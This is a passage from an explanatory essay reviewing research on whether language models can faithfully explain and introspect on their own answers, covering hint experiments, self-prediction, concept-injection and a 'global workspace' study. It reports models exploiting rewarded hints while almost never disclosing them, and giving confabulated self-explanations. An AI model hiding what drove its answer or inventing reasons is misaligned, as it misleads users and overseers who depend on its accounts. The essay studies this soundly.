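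Chen and colleagues also trained Claude further with rewards for correct answers. At first it mentioned hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, a model could earn rewards by choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned using the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

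These results show that a model's written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence, but not that the reasoning never contributes to the answer. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without recording intermediate steps, in which case those steps help produce the answer. An omission is also hard to interpret. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that the hint may not have affected the process that wrote the explanation, or it may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Reading more transcripts cannot show which happened.

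Both models Chen tested are now old, but several 2026 studies that looked at newer models or used other tests also found that a convincing self-explanation need not be faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. If the verdict changes, the edit has found something the verdict depends on. Larger models made more successful edits. When the prompt guided models with rationales, their edits became more convincing, in that they were smaller and closer to what people would have picked out, but they were less likely to change the verdict.

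Statements such as "I'm uncertain" have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that these statements changed when the researchers reworded the description of a situation, even though the state the statements were supposed to describe stayed the same.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to tell which answer a teenager had written, and then explained their mistakes. In 603 sessions, they blamed the text or the set-up only four times. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, for example when it said it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. But when it judged without knowing who had written the answers, it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident.

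The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible writing than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. DeepSeek's explanations could still have been true, since a person can correctly say that she relies on stereotypes and keep relying on them. But anyone who knew the right answer could have guessed the same thing about DeepSeek. To show that a model has some insight into itself, a study has to compare the model's account with an outsider's.

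### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching what they do, whereas a friend has to infer it from their behaviour. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). The usual test for it in a language model is whether the model can describe itself better than a second model that has the same information about the first model's behaviour.

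Felix Binder and colleagues carried out such a test in 2024. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in imaginary situations, such as what the second letter of its reply to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself tended to change too. But the advantage appeared only for simple tasks, and not for predicting properties of longer pieces of the model's own writing.

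Two studies by Siyuan Song and colleagues in 2025 had negative results. In one, they asked 21 models whether sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities each model assigned. If a model had looked inward to answer, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they did not.

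The other study was about temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A model that had just written a sentence could often say whether its temperature was high or low, but Song and colleagues showed that it was judging by the style of the sentence, not by knowledge of its own state. If a user asked for something crazy, the model tended to say that its temperature was high, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

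These findings are compatible with Binder's, because Binder trained models to predict themselves and Song tested them without such training. But training does not always make a model better than other models at predicting its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a reply. Each model learned about itself and about the other. Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, but each one predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself. A model can therefore become a good judge of its own behaviour by learning facts about it that another model could learn just as well.

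### Planting a concept in the model

Lindsey (2025) tried to rule out guesswork by changing Claude's internal activity directly. He recorded the pattern of activity for a concept such as shouting or bread, then added it while Claude was reading something unrelated. He told Claude that researchers might plant a thought this way and asked whether it noticed one. The text was the same whether or not he had planted anything, so Claude could not find the answer in it.

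Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. It sometimes reported that something was unusual before it had written any word related to the concept, so it was not relying only on what it had already written.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Claude usually said the word was an accident. If he also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes gave a reason for writing it. So Claude's answer depended partly on that activity, as a genuine report would, but the reasons it gave were confabulated, like the one given by the man who liked earrings.

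Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this kind of experiment involves privileged access but doubt that the model detects interference with its own activity. In Lindsey's trials, a planted concept always made the model's state unusual, so the model might have detected only that its state was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model strongly towards a concept. Four models with publicly available parameters often misclassified these as trials with a planted concept, even after the researchers explained the difference. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

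Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models seemed to learn labels based on their own internal activity. In one study, a model had learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt gave evidence that it is Rome. The label placed the relative strength of the two answers inside the model in one of three bands. Llama-3-70B gave the right label 46% of the time in one version of the task. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so the task didn't require any information from inside the model.

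For introspection in a strong sense, they also require the model to represent its own states *as* its states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity passed some limit. Its reports might be very reliable, but nothing in the system would represent the activity as its own. This requirement is reasonable for self-awareness, but an explanation can be faithful without meeting it. A user who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer needs a report that depends on whether it did, and a fairly simple mechanism might provide one.

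### Training models to explain their own workings

If models don't explain themselves faithfully by default, developers might train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to explain its own computations better than another model learns to explain them. They took patterns of activity from Llama-3.1-8B and descriptions of what each pattern responds to, such as "city names". They trained several models to produce the description from the pattern.

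The table gives some of the results for patterns the models had not seen in training. For single features, another model scored how closely each description matched a reference description. For whole states of activity, which were unlike the training examples, the score measures how well the description predicted when the pattern was present. Both scores go up to 100.

| Model giving the description | Single features | Whole states of activity |
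|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (describing itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after matching its activity to the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without this step | 63.9 | 12.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own internal activity better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B described it. Li and colleagues concluded that this advantage came at least partly from privileged access. They found the same pattern when models predicted the effect of changing internal activity or removing part of a prompt.

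The advantage may have more to do with architecture than with self-knowledge. Li and colleagues found that a model tends to explain features better the more it resembles the model they come from. Models with the same design and similar training probably store information in similar ways, so one could read another's activity without needing special access to itself. The table supports this interpretation. Llama-3-8B, a different model from the same family, described Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B described itself. The 70-billion-parameter model did much better once the researchers had matched its activity to the smaller model's. Every model in the table also received the same pattern to describe, so none had information that the others lacked.

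The argument from architecture implies that a closely related model might explain an answer as well as the model that gave it, but this does not make the descriptions less accurate. The argument applies less well to explanations that change when the model changes, because another model trained on old facts could not track those changes.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found such changes using planted hints like Chen's. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint, then trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The training also penalised changes in the model's behaviour, but its behaviour still drifted a little. Suppose the model originally answered A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation in the training data would then be that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the trained model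 answers B in both cases, that explanation is out of date, and the faithful one is that removing the hint would make no difference.

When the model's old and current behaviour required different explanations, its explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, although nobody had given it new examples. The figure was 82% for questions about whether it judged people more kindly if they told their own story, and 63% for questions about whether a user's stated role affected its refusals. Without the penalty for changes in behaviour, the model explained its old behaviour better than its current behaviour.

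Guo and colleagues then copied the model's internal activity from one question to another. Copies that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation (correlation 0.89), which suggests that the two depend on much of the same activity. The correlation was only 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. The model might have predicted its answer by working through the question again as if the hint were not there. Even so, knowing whether the answer would have been different without the hint is the sort of knowledge that Woodward's test of causal understanding requires. The researchers claim only that the explanations match the model's behaviour, and they leave open whether it is self-aware.

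Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how a faithful report can develop without any training in reporting. They invented 100 characters with random preferences and trained Qwen3 models to choose on their behalf. Each preference was a set of weights on five properties. Suppose that Gregor Samsa wants a washing machine, and that noise has a weight of −3 and price a weight of −1. To compare two machines, we place each property on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible value) to 1 (the highest), multiply by the weight, and add:

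- *Quiet but expensive:* noise 0.25, price 0.83, total −0.75 − 0.83 = −1.58.
- *Loud but cheap:* noise 0.75, price 0.17, total −2.25 − 0.17 = −2.42.

Samsa should therefore choose the quiet machine. During training, the model saw only the correct choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights and compared its reply with the weights that best explained its choices. The preferences were random, so the model could not use common sense to work out the answer.

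The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose well but did not learn to report faithfully, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they chose.

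The researchers found that information about the preferences moved to earlier layers during training. They suggest that it had previously arrived too late for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences and retrained it from the start, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more faithful. They also compared the components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones, where 1 is a perfect match. This comparison might one day help investigators tell whether a report is faithful when they cannot check it against behaviour.

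The models in this study reported numbers for a fictional character, which is very different from explaining a medical diagnosis. Their success after training also doesn't show what ordinary models can do. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report simple internal signals, but leaves open whether models without this training have privileged access. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude from the research as a whole that privileged access seems possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

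### What a model can put into words

Atkinson's result suggests that a model can use information it cannot yet report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, provides more direct evidence for this. Most of its experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares language models with the human brain. It notes that our brains adjust our posture and control our breathing without our noticing, but that we can describe a plan to go shopping. According to global workspace theory, we can report something when the brain makes it available to many different processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, contributed to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language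 Models*.

To find what a model could report, the researchers measured how small changes in its internal activity affect the words it produces, both immediately and later on. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word when an occasion arises. "J-space" is their name for the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. It comes from the Jacobian, the mathematical object that records the effects of small changes.

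In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly present in the J-space just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

They then divided the activity for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part made up only about 6 to 7% of the activity's variance. But when the researchers swapped one concept's inside part for another's, the new concept appeared among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength worked in only 5%, and even this small effect disappeared when they prevented the outside part from changing the J-space. Claude's reports therefore depended almost entirely on the small part of its activity inside the J-space.

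Information outside the J-space can affect what Claude does. When researchers gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word, it chose a word that fitted the tense, but the word "past" did not appear in the J-space. When they asked instead when the events took place, "past" appeared there as Claude read the same passage. Similarly, a fielder may use the angle of her gaze to catch a ball without being able to say so.

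Asking a model to explain itself is a problem because the question may lead the model to work out something it could not have reported when it gave the answer. This may have happened when Claude described how it had added 36 and 59, but that case involved an older model, and Anthropic's experiments on the J-space do not show that it did.

Claude uses the J-space for more than reports. When researchers suppressed it, Claude could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space, though neither was in the text. So when a model reasons in several steps, it may be able to report some of them. It might not report them accurately when asked, though, and saying that it was thinking of nine would still not explain why.

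The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of what a model can report. They do not claim that the model has all the machinery that the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

### How much of the complaint survives

Language models can sometimes explain why an answer is right, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. In that sense, the claim that they have no explanation of their outputs is false. The claim is also too strong about self-explanation, because Qwen3-8B learned to say whether a hint had changed its answer, and when its behaviour changed, its explanations mostly changed to match.

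The evidence gives only limited reason to trust a model's own account of why it gave a particular answer. In three-quarters of the cases where a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention the hint. The best evidence of faithful reports comes from models that researchers trained on narrow tasks and could check independently. A user who asks an ordinary chatbot why it gave an answer may get a sound reason to accept it. To learn whether that was the model's reason, she would have to change the relevant facts and see whether the answer changed, or rely on someone who had examined the model's internal workings.
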